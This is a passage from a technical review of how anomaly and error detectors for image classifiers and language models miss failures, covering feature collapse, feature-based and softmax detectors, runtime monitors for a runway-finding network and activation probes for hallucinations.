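Combining evidence from features and logits did not help consistently either. Summing the Mahalanobis and softmax scores improved detection of Textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on the other two collections. When an anomalous input has the same features as a normal one, both scores are the same for the two inputs, so their sum cannot distinguish them.

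Generative models seem to avoid the problem, because they learn how familiar images are distributed instead of how to tell classes apart. But a low probability under that distribution is not the same as a high probability of coming from elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the latter depends on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and a generative model of familiar images supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example with single numbers, where familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2. A model centred on 0 fits the familiar data perfectly and detects unfamiliar values with an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred very far to the left fits terribly, yet it reaches 0.92, because its probabilities simply fall as the value rises. In their experiments with images, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well on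 iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, whose images it often reconstructed accurately despite never having trained on them.

The missing numerator is a problem for every detector. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs are relevant. They blame the failures of generative models on inaccurate estimates of the familiar distribution, which is compatible with Li and colleagues' argument that even a perfect estimate would not be enough. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but the theorem applies to this method too, since somebody has to decide which distributions to consider.

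### Keeping different inputs apart

Another approach is to prevent feature collapse while the network trains. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, describe the bi-Lipschitz constraint that several such methods aim for:

K(L) × d(x, y) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K(U) × d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between two inputs, f(x) and f(y) are their features, and K(L) and K(U) are positive constants. The lower bound rules out collapse. If K(L) = 0.1, two images that are 20 apart must have features at least 2 apart. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in the image from causing a large change in the features, which would make the network less robust.

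The usual way to approximate this combines residual connections with spectral normalization. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + r(x). Spectral normalization limits the factor c by which r can stretch distances. Then

‖x + r(x) − y − r(y)‖ ≥ ‖x − y‖ − ‖r(x) − r(y)‖ ≥ (1 − c) × ‖x − y‖

A block with c = 0.5 can at most halve the distance between two inputs. Ten such blocks in a row could still shrink it about a thousandfold.

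Practical networks don't meet the conditions of this proof. It requires c to be below 1, but van Amersfoort and colleagues allowed a normalization constant of 3, the lowest value that preserved accuracy. They also acknowledge that layers which reduce an image's resolution are not bi-Lipschitz. More fundamentally, their network turns 3,072 numbers into 640 features, and any continuous function that does this gives some different inputs the same output. The lower bound therefore cannot hold for all possible images, though it might hold for the much smaller set of realistic ones.

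A constraint that guarantees distance might still use the wrong kind of distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 5.5. Replacing a six-by-six-pixel patch, which might contain the only unfamiliar object, moves it about 5.2 if each value in the patch changes by 0.5. A constraint based on this distance protects the harmless brightening slightly more than the important change to the patch.

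The reported gains are large on easy tests. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' comparison, one version of deep kernel learning separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it. But the two networks also had different architectures, and an ordinary classifier with the constrained network's architecture scored 0.932, so the constraint may explain only a small part of the improvement.

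Mukhoti and colleagues kept an ordinary output layer and, after training, fitted one Gaussian per class to the features. Their method, DDU, beat the softmax score on all their small-image tests. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because they fool such networks, DDU scored only 0.594 with a ResNet-50 and 0.632 with a wider network. The softmax score was about 0.505, close to chance.

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, tested the constraints on harder tasks. The constraints reduced collapse in toy examples, mostly because of the residual connections. They improved detection on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a collection of tissue images. They also made networks less accurate under altered conditions. For example, a network that had learned from grey digits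 and retained information about colour was worse at reading coloured digits. Charpentier and colleagues also found that training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse, whereas Garrepalli, using an oracle, found much more information after such training. These findings can both be true, because a network can retain many details and still lose others completely. In both studies, reconstruction improved practical detection on photographs little or not at all.

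All these results concern unfamiliar images. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the methods could separate right answers from wrong ones on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs. This test is closer to what matters for joint failures. The two columns below come from different networks, so only comparisons within a column are fair. SNGP combines spectral normalization with an approximate Gaussian process in place of the output layer.

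| AUROC | CIFAR-10 against house numbers (Mukhoti and colleagues) | Right against wrong answers, corrupted CIFAR-10 (Postels and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.782 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.673 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.833 |
| Ensemble | 0.977 | 0.850 |

Of the four methods, DDU was the best at recognizing house numbers and the worst at recognizing errors. On images from a driving simulator with changing light and rain, its AUROC for errors was 0.467, worse than chance, while softmax entropy reached 0.854. Postels and colleagues attribute this to the extra information in the features, much of which has no bearing on whether the answer is right. SNGP, which derives its uncertainty from the prediction, did better than softmax entropy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Postels and colleagues also found that strengthening the bi-Lipschitz constraint did not reliably improve detection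 of unfamiliar inputs or errors. When a network preserves more differences between inputs, its detector has more information to use but can also flag more images that the network classifies correctly.

### Earlier layers and small weights

A detector can also avoid some collapse by reading activations from earlier layers, which may still contain information that later layers discard. If the activations for a dog and a cat first become indistinguishable in the last layer, a detector that reads an earlier layer can still tell them apart.

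Garrepalli compared two adjacent layers in a network trained to pull images of the same class together and push different classes apart. The oracle that named individual classes scored 0.775 on the final features and 0.818 on those one layer earlier, so the last step had lost some information. But the earlier features were harder for two standard outlier detectors to use, since they had no examples of new classes. Their AUROCs fell from 0.679 on the final features to 0.428 on the earlier ones, and from 0.660 to 0.462.

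Combining layers can work better, as Lee and colleagues found with the Mahalanobis score. But Mukhoti and colleagues note that this method's competitive results depended on tuning with examples of unfamiliar inputs, which an operator may not have. A detector could also use its own encoder instead of the network's layers.

Rabinowitz and colleagues look for unused information between the features and the logits. Many of the output layer's weights are close to zero, because a feature that matters for one class is often irrelevant to another. The layer therefore weakens many features before adding them up to get each logit. An unfamiliar image may be highly unusual in those features without changing the logit much.

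If a class weights two features by 1 and 0.01, a familiar image with features (8, 1) gets a logit of 8.01, and an unfamiliar one with features (8, 9) gets 8.09. A detector that scores familiarity by the size of the logit alone would rate the unfamiliar image as slightly more familiar, even though its second feature is nine times as large.

COSTARR, the method that Rabinowitz and colleagues propose, uses the features both before and after this weakening. For an image that the network assigns to class m, it multiplies each feature by its weight for that class, which gives a second list, H:

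H = (w₁h₁, w₂h₂, …)

It joins the original features h and the list H into one long list C, and compares C with its average μ over the training images that the network correctly assigned to class m. The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between the two lists, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. COSTARR then multiplies the result by the largest logit, λ, which it has also rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

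s(x) = λ × ½ × [1 + C · μ / (‖C‖ × ‖μ‖)]

Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate the effect with one ImageNet class. Familiar images of the class had an average logit of 8.96, and the unfamiliar images that the network most confidently assigned to it averaged 8.14. COSTARR separated the two groups much more clearly, with average scores of 0.647 and 0.369. The researchers report statistically significant improvements over earlier methods across five network architectures and several collections of unfamiliar images. Removing either the original features or the weighted ones made the results worse.

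COSTARR can recover only information that the last layer weakens. If an unfamiliar image has exactly the same features as a familiar one, h, H and the logits all match, so both images get the same score. COSTARR is also suited to catching errors on familiar images. When the network misclassifies one, COSTARR compares it with the average of the wrong class, which tends to lower its score. Rabinowitz and colleagues list this as a limitation because the method may declare a known object unknown, but they add that rejecting a wrong answer may be beneficial in practice.

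## Image classifiers: which errors the detectors miss

Most studies of image classifiers report the network's error rate on familiar images and the detector's miss rate on unfamiliar ones. Those two numbers can't give a joint failure rate, because they describe different images. A few studies record both whether the network was wrong and whether the detector flagged the image, for every image.

### Tests that ignore the network's answers

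A standard benchmark mixes the classifier's own test images with images from another dataset and scores the detector on how well it tells the two apart. The score doesn't depend on the classifier's answers, so the detector gets credit for accepting one of the classifier's test images even when the classifier mislabels it.

Counting a network's own errors as well as unfamiliar inputs can change which network looks safer. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix improved the detection of handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but it made the network's confidence less useful for detecting its own errors. The ordinary network scored better on a joint measure that penalizes accepting either misclassified images or digits.

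Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. It missed some of the networks' errors and rejected many correct answers on brightened, blurred and pixelated images. They then scored six real detectors on 54 combinations of network and test set, once on detecting unfamiliar images and once on detecting the network's errors, and the rankings differed. One of the six, Outside-the-Box, records the range of each feature among the training images and raises an alarm when a new image falls outside these ranges. It was clearly the most cautious detector only when scored on detecting errors.

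A simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 75% of the networks' errors on average, so its conditional miss rate was 25%. About a third of its alarms were for correct answers. The miss rate fell to 23% when Guérin and colleagues built the boxes without misclassified training images. Their ResNet-34 had misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but including such images makes a box much larger because they tend to have outlying features. It also means the detector treats some of the network's mistakes as examples of normal behaviour.

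Most detectors, unlike Outside-the-Box, need a separate threshold. For those, Guérin and colleagues used the best threshold for each test, which an operator could not know in advance. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) examined how much this matters, using 24 combinations of dataset, network and detector and nine kinds of altered, attacked or new images. Detectors did best when the researchers tuned the threshold on samples of the same problem that the detector would later face. Adding samples of the eight other problems did not make up for the lack of those samples. Published results that assume the best threshold are therefore probably too optimistic, though the study ranks the approaches statistically and doesn't estimate how many more errors a detector would miss.

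### Softmax against its rivals

The broadest early comparison on actual errors came from Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. To compute their measure, AURC, one ranks the test images by the detector's score, accepts a growing share of them from the top, and averages the error rate among the accepted images over all shares. Lower is better. These are their results for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches:

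| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animals, same source as training (iWildCam) | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| Tissue from a new source (Camelyon) | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| Objects from new subclasses (BREEDS) | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 mixed with CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| House-number digits, some never trained on | 14.7% | 12.4% |

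Mahalanobis distance beat softmax scores only in some of the tests with entirely new classes, the kind of test that makes up benchmarks for unfamiliar inputs. Softmax scores were best or close to best in all the other tests, and no other method beat them over the full range of failures.

Softmax's poor reputation as an error detector comes partly from rounding. When a computer stores numbers at the usual 32-bit precision, a top probability very close to 1 becomes exactly 1. This happened to 82% of the vision transformer's answers on CIFAR-10, so the detector could not rank those answers against each other. Its AUROC for errors was 85.9%, compared with 94.9% at 64-bit precision. A new detector may therefore outperform the 32-bit version only because of rounding.

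These findings date from 2022, but the 2026 comparison by Krumpl and colleagues also found softmax far better than nearest-neighbour distance at separating wrong answers from right ones. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, October 2026) offers an explanation. It starts with a reason to expect that features would help. In a network with 768 features, a small change to them affects the top softmax probability only if it has a component along one particular direction, so the other 767 directions could hold a great deal of evidence that this probability does not reflect.

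Much of the information in feature detectors' scores is already in the softmax probability. Comparing an image with training images of its predicted class, rather than with all training images, raised a feature detector's AUROC for detecting errors by 5.6 points when the detector was used alone. The improvement shrank to about 0.2 points when Shin and Kim combined the detector with softmax. The class comparison had mostly measured how clearly the image belonged to its class, which the softmax probability already reflects. Two detectors that read the same network can therefore miss many of the same errors even if their formulas are very different.

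Their own method, CANARY, tries to keep only the evidence that softmax lacks. It removes the 512 directions along which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and measures how far what remains is from the same remainder in training images of the predicted class. It then converts both scores to percentiles. Let s(r) be the share of correctly classified validation images whose remainder is more unusual than this one's, and s(m) the share that have a lower softmax probability. The combined score is

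S = w × ln s(m) + (1 − w) × ln s(r)

where w is a weight that Shin and Kim tune on familiar images. Suppose that w is 0.8. An image with a fairly confident answer, s(m) = 0.8, but a very unusual remainder, s(r) = 0.02, gets a score of −0.96. A less confident image with s(m) = 0.4 and an ordinary remainder, s(r) = 0.5, gets −0.87. CANARY would therefore reject the more confident answer first.

CANARY matched or improved on softmax in 382 of 385 combinations of network and altered test set. The gains were largest on natural changes, such as photographs chosen because networks get them wrong, and small where softmax already worked well. For two versions of the same vision transformer, CANARY improved on softmax by 0.42 percentage points on the version with the weaker softmax score and by 0.08 on the other. Shin and Kim measured how well the scores rank images, so their results don't give a conditional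 miss rate.

The benefit of reading activations also depends on the type of error. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) studied a network that finds objects in images and draws boxes around them. Adding the network's internal features to an error estimator that otherwise read only the network's output helped overall in 15 of 16 conditions. It helped with boxes around empty background, duplicate boxes and badly placed boxes in all 16 conditions, but it helped with wrong classes, the only error an image classifier can make, in just two.

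### Familiar backgrounds

A network may learn to recognize water birds by the water. It will then label a boat on a lake as a water bird, and a detector that reads the same features may accept the label for the same reason. Researchers call a cue like the water spurious because it correlates with the correct label in training but isn't part of what the label describes.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained ResNet-18 networks to tell water birds from land birds, and varied how often each kind appeared on its usual background. They then showed the networks scenes of land and water, for which neither answer was right. The networks labelled 94% of the water scenes as water birds and 81% of the land scenes as land birds. Because every answer is wrong, the miss rates below are also conditional miss rates. The detector used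 the energy score, with 5% false alarms:

| Birds on their usual background in training | Misses on land and water scenes | Misses on other scenes (LSUN) | Misses on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 22.6% | 15.3% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 43.3% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 52.7% | 43.9% |

Misses rose with the spurious correlation, but the familiar background can't fully explain them. At a 50% correlation, the background gives no information about the bird, yet the detector missed 60% of the land and water scenes, perhaps because they resemble the training photographs in other ways. The rise to 74% is also not much larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 12 points. Misses rose more on house numbers, which share no backgrounds with the bird photographs. Relying on backgrounds seems to damage detection in general, possibly because the network learns less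 about the birds themselves.

Reading features instead of logits helped mainly with the unrelated images. At 70%, Mahalanobis distance missed only 0.8% of those, against 47.5% for maximum softmax probability. On land and water scenes it still missed 69%, against 75% for softmax. In a second experiment, a network learned to recognize grey hair from portraits in which most grey-haired people were men. It labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired, and Mahalanobis distance missed 79% of them. GRAM largely avoided this problem on coloured digits, where colour was the misleading cue. It missed only 4% of the unfamiliar images that had familiar colours, while energy missed 30%. GRAM's use of many layers may have helped, but on the portraits it missed 81%.

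Ming and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified classifier with two classes, whose features combine evidence from the object with evidence from the background. If an unfamiliar object gives no evidence for either class, only the background affects the answer:

p(class 1) = σ(2βb + log(η / (1 − η)))

Here b is the strength of the background cue in this image, β is how strongly the classifier relies on it, η is the share of training images in class 1, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) turns the total into a probability. With equally common classes and β = 1, a neutral background (b = 0) gives a probability of 50%, b = 1.5 gives 95% and b = 3 gives 99.8%. The background alone can raise the classifier's confidence on an unfamiliar input to any level below 100%. This holds even for some classifiers that work equally well in every training environment, because they can achieve that by relying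 on a background cue.

The theorem is about confidence, so it applies most directly to detectors that read the output. In the model, the features still contain evidence of the unfamiliar object that a detector reading them could in principle use. A real network may have discarded that evidence, which would be a case of feature collapse.

Later work has looked for remedies. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still described the effect on detection as underexplored, and proposed refining the typical features that a detector compares new images against. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) scores the parts of an image separately, because features computed from the full image often include the background, which can make the detector miss more anomalies. Attackers can also craft inputs that deceive a classifier and its detector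 together.

### Three monitors for a runway finder

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) recorded both outcomes for every image. Their network finds the runway in pictures from an aircraft's landing approach. They counted it as wrong if it missed the runway, reported a false one or placed its box too inaccurately. It was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data.

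They built three monitors that read different things:

- The position monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are within the limits specified for a landing.
- The image monitor checks four simple properties of the picture, such as brightness and the amount of edges, against their range in training.
- The activation monitor works like Outside-the-Box. It reads the network's last layer for each runway the network reports, and compares the values with those from correct detections in training.

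Dario and colleagues report three shares of all images. Safety gain is the share where the network is wrong and the monitor rejects its answer. Residual hazard is the share where the network is wrong and the monitor accepts its answer. Availability cost is the share where the network is right and the monitor rejects its answer. The last two columns below follow from these figures. For example, the activation monitor's conditional miss rate is 0.162/0.202, or 80%.

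| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Conditional miss rate | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 20.2% |
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 77% | 19.6% |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 80% | 19.9% |
| Activation | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 80% | 18.1% |
| Position and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 63% | 19.5% |
| Position and activation | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 63% | 17.6% |
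| Image and activation | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 65% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 52% | 17.7% |

Each monitor alone missed about four in five errors. The activation monitor was the most selective, since it rejected 20% of wrong answers but only 8% of right ones. The position monitor rejected 23% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, so rejecting a fifth of the images at random would have worked almost as well.

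Using all three monitors cut undetected errors by nearly half, but mostly because the system rejected 41% of all images. Among the images it accepted, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

The three monitors missed errors almost independently of each other. 52% of the errors went undetected by all three, compared with the 0.77 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 49% expected if their misses were fully independent. This is encouraging for monitors that read different things, although alarms raised at random would also be independent, and two of these monitors were not much better than random.

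Dario and colleagues then added noise, blur, fog or extra brightness to the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network misclassified 81.6% of them. The activation monitor missed 94% of those errors, yet it rejected 46% of the correct answers. On the clean images, the correlation φ between an answer being wrong and the monitor accepting it was about −0.15, and it should be negative for a useful error detector. Under the heaviest noise it was about +0.46, so the monitor accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones.

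A likely reason is that this monitor reads activations only for runways that the network reports. When noise makes the network miss the runway, the monitor probably has nothing to check. When the network does find the runway, the noise makes its activations look unusual, and the monitor rejects a correct answer. Noise can therefore make both the network and the monitor fail, even if no noisy image produces normal-looking activations.

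Under heavy noise, the image monitor missed no errors because it rejected every image. Under medium frosted blur, which makes a picture look as if it was taken through frosted glass, the image monitor and the activation monitor each missed 85% of the errors. Used together, they missed 71%, about what would be expected if their misses were independent. Dario and colleagues conclude that false alarms are still too frequent for safety-critical use.

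### Evidence from earlier layers

Errors that the last layer hides may show up earlier in the network. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) trains a separate small classifier on each layer of a vision transformer and defines a recovery rate, the share of the final layer's errors for which at least one layer gives the right answer:

recovery rate = (accuracy if any layer may be right − final accuracy) / (100 − final accuracy)

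If the final layer is right on 90% of images and at least one layer is right on 96%, the recovery rate is 60%. This is an upper limit, because an operator wouldn't know which layer is right. A detector could raise an alarm whenever the layers disagree, but it would then also reject the final layer's correct answers on images that an earlier layer got wrong.

Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, tried to predict errors from how activations change between layers. The idea is that they change more abruptly when the network is about to make a mistake. Arunan measured the change, called spectral drift, as the distance between the frequency patterns F of successive layers' activations:

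D(k) = ‖F(A(k)) − F(A(k+1))‖

In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, drift was 1.9% higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The difference is statistically significant but small. If drift is normally distributed in both groups, the difference corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.55.

Arunan then trained a small second network on frequency patterns and summary statistics from five points in the ResNet-50. Its average AUROC for detecting errors was 79.0%, against 50.5% for maximum softmax probability. However, the three training runs scored 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, so one was no better than chance. In the run that scored 90.9%, removing the frequency patterns from the input raised the score to 95.8%, which suggests that the detector's performance did not come from spectral drift. The errors used to train and test the detector also both came from the CIFAR-10 validation set.

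Arunan's softmax figure, which is near chance, is the most doubtful. Jaeger and colleagues measured 93.7% for softmax on CIFAR-10 with a network of about the same accuracy, and even severe rounding lowered it only to 92.0%. The difference suggests a fault in Arunan's comparison, and if there is one, the reported 28-point advantage is weak evidence of what activations can add. CANARY's gains are far smaller, but they are better evidence that activations can expose errors the output does not, because Shin and Kim measured them against a softmax score that worked.

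## Language models: errors that look like familiar knowledge inside

Some of a language model's answers are false but fluent and plausible, and researchers call these hallucinations. One common way to catch them is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and predicts whether the answer is right. Like a detector attached to an image classifier, a probe can miss an error whose activations resemble those that produce a correct answer.

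### How a model recalls a fact

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a list of activations for every token, and a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The activations of the last token determine what comes next. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, start from an account of recall that Mor Geva and colleagues published in 2023. For the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", it has three steps:

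1. In the early layers, the activations at the name come to encode facts linked to Obama, such as Honolulu, Chicago and the presidency.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token.
3. In the upper layers, the model picks out the fact that fits the prompt and produces "Honolulu".

The last step can go wrong because "Obama" often appears near "Chicago" in the training text. If that association outweighs the correct one, the model answers "Chicago", much as an image classifier may call a boat a water bird because of the water. For the prompt "Barack Obama taught law in the city of", the same association would produce the same word, and the answer would be right. In both cases the model recognizes the name, carries strong associations forward and gives a confident answer. A probe that mainly measures whether this happened would accept both answers. To catch the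 error, it would need evidence that "Chicago" does not fit "born". (Cheang and colleagues' own example of a correct answer has Obama studying in Chicago, which is the same kind of mistake. He studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and later worked and taught in Chicago.)

A wrong answer about an obscure person is easier for the detector to spot. Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", the model might answer "Portland", but it has little information about that name to carry forward, so its activations differ from those behind a correct answer.

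### Familiar names and unfamiliar facts

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found activations that seem to record whether a model recognizes a name. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction often responds to one recognizable thing. Some directions were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One "unknown" direction responded to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and to the film title "20 Angry Men".

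To find out whether these directions influence the answer, they added a multiple of a direction d to the activations x while the model was running:

x → x + αd

Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. In one example, it also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but led the model to invent facts about a player who does not exist.

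The directions also affect how the model moves information from the name to the last token. Pushing the activations along the "unknown" direction reduced later layers' attention to the name, even for known names, and pushing them along the "known" direction increased it. The pushes were about twice the usual size of the activations, and the effects were weaker in two larger models. The experiments therefore show that this signal can permit or suppress an answer, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

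The signal reflects whether the model knows the name, not whether it knows the fact in question. A player's name would count as known even if the model knew the player's team and height but not the birthplace. If a user asked for the birthplace, the signal would permit an answer, the model might invent a plausible city, and a detector that reads the same signal would not flag the error. Ferrando and colleagues did not test this case, but it follows from how they defined a known name. Dietterich and Guyer found similar misses in image classifiers, where an unfamiliar object with enough familiar features raised no alarm.

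The activations do contain some evidence about whether the answer will be right. In a chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found another direction that is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain matters. Its activation before the model had written anything separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. But the test included questions about unknown names, so part of that figure may again come from recognizing names.

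### Errors that depend on the name

Cheang and colleagues tested whether false answers that draw on strong associations are harder to detect. They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Whenever a model answered wrongly, they ran the prompt again with attention from the name blocked, so that later tokens could not use it. They measured how far this changed the model's probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

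JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

Here p and q are the probabilities of a given next token before and after blocking, m is their average, and the sums run over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero if blocking changes nothing, and with natural logarithms it cannot exceed 0.69.

As an invented example, suppose the Obama prompt gives Chicago a probability of 70%, Honolulu 20% and all other cities 10%. Blocking the name leaves only a sentence about someone's birthplace, and the probabilities become 5%, 1% and 94%. The divergence is about 0.42. For Brenda Johnston, blocking the name might lower "Portland" from 8% to 5%, a divergence of only 0.002, because the model was barely using her name.

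Cheang and colleagues set the threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. They call an error whose divergence is above the threshold an associated hallucination, and any other error an unassociated one.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

About one error in six or seven was associated. The researchers then tested five detectors, training each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

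| Detector reads | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral's AUROCs ranged from 0.46 to 0.63 on associated errors and from 0.81 to 0.92 on unassociated ones. Asking for five answers and checking whether they agreed did no better, with AUROCs of about 0.62 and 0.84.

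Cheang and colleagues also give detection rates at fixed thresholds. At a middle threshold, a detector missed 13% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. For associated errors, it missed 40% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

### How much the sorting rule explains

An error counts as associated only if the answer depends heavily on the name. Successful recall typically depends heavily on the name too, so attention to the name was bound to look similar for associated errors and correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to two other interventions, one corrupting the activations at the name and the other at the last token. Both had about as much effect on associated errors as on correct answers, and much less on unassociated errors.

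They describe these interventions as independent validation, which is only partly true. Information about the name can reach the answer only through attention, so if blocking attention changes the answer, corrupting the name's activations will usually change it too.

Measurements that the rule doesn't use are better evidence. Activations at the name were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% smaller for unassociated errors in the middle layers. At the last token, unassociated errors formed their own cluster (separation of 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1), while associated errors lay among the correct answers (0.00).

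The rule did not guarantee the probe results either, because it removes one clue, weak dependence on the name, but leaves any other sign of falsehood in place. If the activations contained a strong, separate signal of truth, a probe with 2,000 training examples might well have found it. The best probe reached only 0.69. Even that score could slightly overstate how well probes detect falsehood, because every associated error depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, and a probe could gain something by flagging unusually strong dependence.

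The "one in six" figure for associated errors depends on the rule's threshold. A lower threshold would move more errors into that class and probably make the class easier to detect.

### Popular subjects and refusal training

Associated errors are more common for famous people. Cheang and colleagues used monthly Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a name appears in training text. In Llama's least popular group, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, 52% were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. The model was wrong about half as often about people in the most popular group, but associated errors made up 29% of its mistakes there, compared with about 1% in the least popular group.

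If the miss rates of 13% and 40% applied to both groups, the conditional miss rate would rise from about 13% to 21%. The monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested also became less effective as the driver improved. A detector tested mainly on obscure names could therefore miss a larger share of errors than its tests suggested when users mostly ask about celebrities.

Retraining the model to decline such questions runs into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained one copy of Llama to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated errors, while keeping 1,000 correct answers unchanged. On new prompts, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had previously answered correctly. Another copy, trained to refuse prompts that had produced associated errors,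 refused only 33% of new prompts of that kind.

These results all come from two fairly small models completing short sentences about people. Cheang and colleagues did not test long answers or models that reason step by step before answering.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

In the Obama example, the model may or may not have learned where Obama was born. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, focused on errors a model makes even though it has evidently learned the answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, extended the work to more natural prompts. They asked three models each trivia question six times and counted the answer as known if all six replies were correct. Then they changed the text around the question.

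Even harmless changes to the prompt caused errors. Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be truthful and accurate it named the Arctic fox. Depending on the model, dataset and type of prompt, models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 14% of known questions after such changes.

Simhi and colleagues measured the models' certainty in three ways, including the probability of the first word of the answer. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated these errors from correct answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors still fell on the "certain" side. A larger model, Gemma-2-27B, was about as certain of its errors as the 9B version. Training to follow instructions made at least one model, Mistral, more certain of its errors. About a fifth of its errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version and at least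 0.9 in the instruction-trained version.

The earlier paper by Simhi and colleagues had shown that systems which withhold uncertain answers let many confident errors through, which is close to true by definition. In *HACK*, a probe on the fifteenth layer caught confident errors nearly as well as other errors, while certainty-based methods did much worse on them. Adding extra confident errors to the probe's training data improved it slightly.

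This seems to conflict with the near-chance results on associated errors. One possible explanation is that a model that knows the right answer has some trace of it in its activations even when it gives the wrong one. Cheang and colleagues' associated errors may include many cases where the model never learned the right answer, so its activations would contain no such trace. The comparison in *HACK* also favours probes, because the researchers selected errors for high certainty rather than for activations that resemble successful recall.

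Different models tended to fail on different known questions. For any two models, both failed on 9% to 16% of the questions that at least one got wrong. This overlap is low, as Simhi and colleagues stress, but it is higher than the 2% or so to 8% that independent errors would produce at the models' error rates of 4% to 14%. The failures were therefore diverse but not independent, as with the interceptor programs. The diversity is one reason to consider probes that read another model.

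### Matching detectors to errors

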